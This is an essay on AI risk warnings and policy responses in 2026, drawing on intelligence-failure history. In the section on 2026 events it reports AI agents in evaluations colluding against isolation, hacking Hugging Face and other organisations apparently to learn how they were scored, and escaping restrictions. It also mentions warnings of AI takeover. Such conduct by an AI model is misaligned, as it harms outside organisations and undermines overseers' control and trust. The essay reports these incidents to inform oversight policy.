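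Richard Betts, a political scientist, examined a wider range of failures in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He concluded that decision-makers had made the crucial mistakes most often, analysts sometimes, and the people who collected information seldom. He also thought that some failures were inevitable because every remedy has a drawback. For example, lowering the threshold for an alarm produces more false alarms.

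A false alarm can weaken the response to a later warning. In spring 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come, which strengthened the reputation of the head of military intelligence, who had called war unlikely. In October he again thought war unlikely, the government delayed full mobilisation, and Egypt and Syria attacked.

If Betts is right, better tests of AI will achieve little unless the people who receive the results are prepared to use them. But the comparison with war is limited, because a surprise attack is obvious once it happens, whereas people may still disagree about whether AI is transforming society when the transformation is well under way.

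### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

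The companies reacted fairly quickly. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past another restriction. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) mentions continuing warnings from people working in the industry who fear that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control.

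Congress moved more slowly. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump encouraged the industry to police itself and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord has had some practical effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports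 that the White House later gave companies until 31 December to hire external auditors.

These events fit Yudkowsky's main prediction, because none produced general agreement that it was time to act. But he also expected prominent heads of AI research to keep ridiculing fears of catastrophe until the end. Instead, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

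Fear of being overtaken is a much better explanation than embarrassment for why someone who says this in public continues to build more powerful models. A company that stops alone can be overtaken, whereas a student who leaves a smoky room alone loses little. Even if every company knew that the others were equally worried, each would still have that reason to continue.

AP reports that Trump considers AI critical to global competition and the stock market, so his refusal doesn't look like embarrassment either. In terms of the cost-loss rule, he thinks the precaution has a high cost, so stronger evidence of danger might not change his decision unless it also changed his view of that cost.

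### Responses to METR's November report

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was the closest thing to an alarm among forecasters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the probability of such a fast pace at only about 4 per cent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

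The newsletter objects that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same. But people had good reason to discount the claims of a company about to sell shares. METR gave them a source they could cite without relying on the company's word or their own judgement. Grace thinks this is much of what a fire alarm does.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Nobody can say how much of this was due to METR. Amodei had called for a slower pace before METR finished its work, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

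Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four, however fast the rest of the work becomes. The limit would be less effective if companies made bigger improvements in each generation or left most of the research to older models.

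Others reacted differently. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also feared that existing companies would write the rules to keep out new ones. Representative Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough and called for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

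By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
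| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

This is closer to the gradual escalation that Grace describes than to Yudkowsky's picture of people waiting in the smoke. Voters also seem concerned. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in the midterms. The Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have promised investigations.

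Still, lawmakers' concern doesn't always follow the evidence about AI. AP reports that urgency in Congress grew in early December after hearings about a security scandal at the chip-maker Nvidia. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would have little to do with how near general intelligence was, and Congress's reaction is at least a mild example of this.

Committee politics may cause further delay. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) favours a single committee from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own powers. These leaders resemble the managers Ansoff described, who stand to lose importance if the organisation accepts the news.

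It is unclear whether this process is fast enough. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. Congress would also have to pass the bill, which has one Republican sponsor, and Trump could veto it.

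### Who can see the signals

Yudkowsky's point about the leading team matters more when companies keep their best models private. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The paper also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor, but an undisclosed one might.

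People outside an AI company also have a security reason to want these answers. An AI system that does research inside the company can access the company's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who gained control of such a system could subtly influence later AI systems.

A company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to emphasise. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

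One remedy is to place outside evaluators in each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this in September, and Amodei now wants the law to require it. Embedded evaluators could notice changes as they happened, whereas METR's assessment covered about 11 weeks. They might also hear of failed tests and unexplained behaviour that nobody thought to put in a report. But like METR, they would depend on the company for access and might hesitate to criticise it.

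Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not need a company's invitation. But the government would have to hire people who understand the research, and companies competing for them can pay far more. Independent auditors are a compromise. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier AI developer, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If so, evaluators should start work before they are urgently needed.

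Companies have a fair case for keeping some of this information from the public, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's report, but not for withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Banks already show their supervisors information they don't show competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report without making it public. The main danger is a leak, since a regulator holding every company's methods would be an obvious target for spies.

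Confidential disclosure also wouldn't solve the problem Betts identified. Evaluators might see a dangerous change and tell an official who does nothing, and the public would never know. A law could require the official to reply in writing by a fixed date. It could also require the regulator to announce that a company had passed an agreed level, without saying how. Rival companies and voters would then know that everyone else had heard the same warning.
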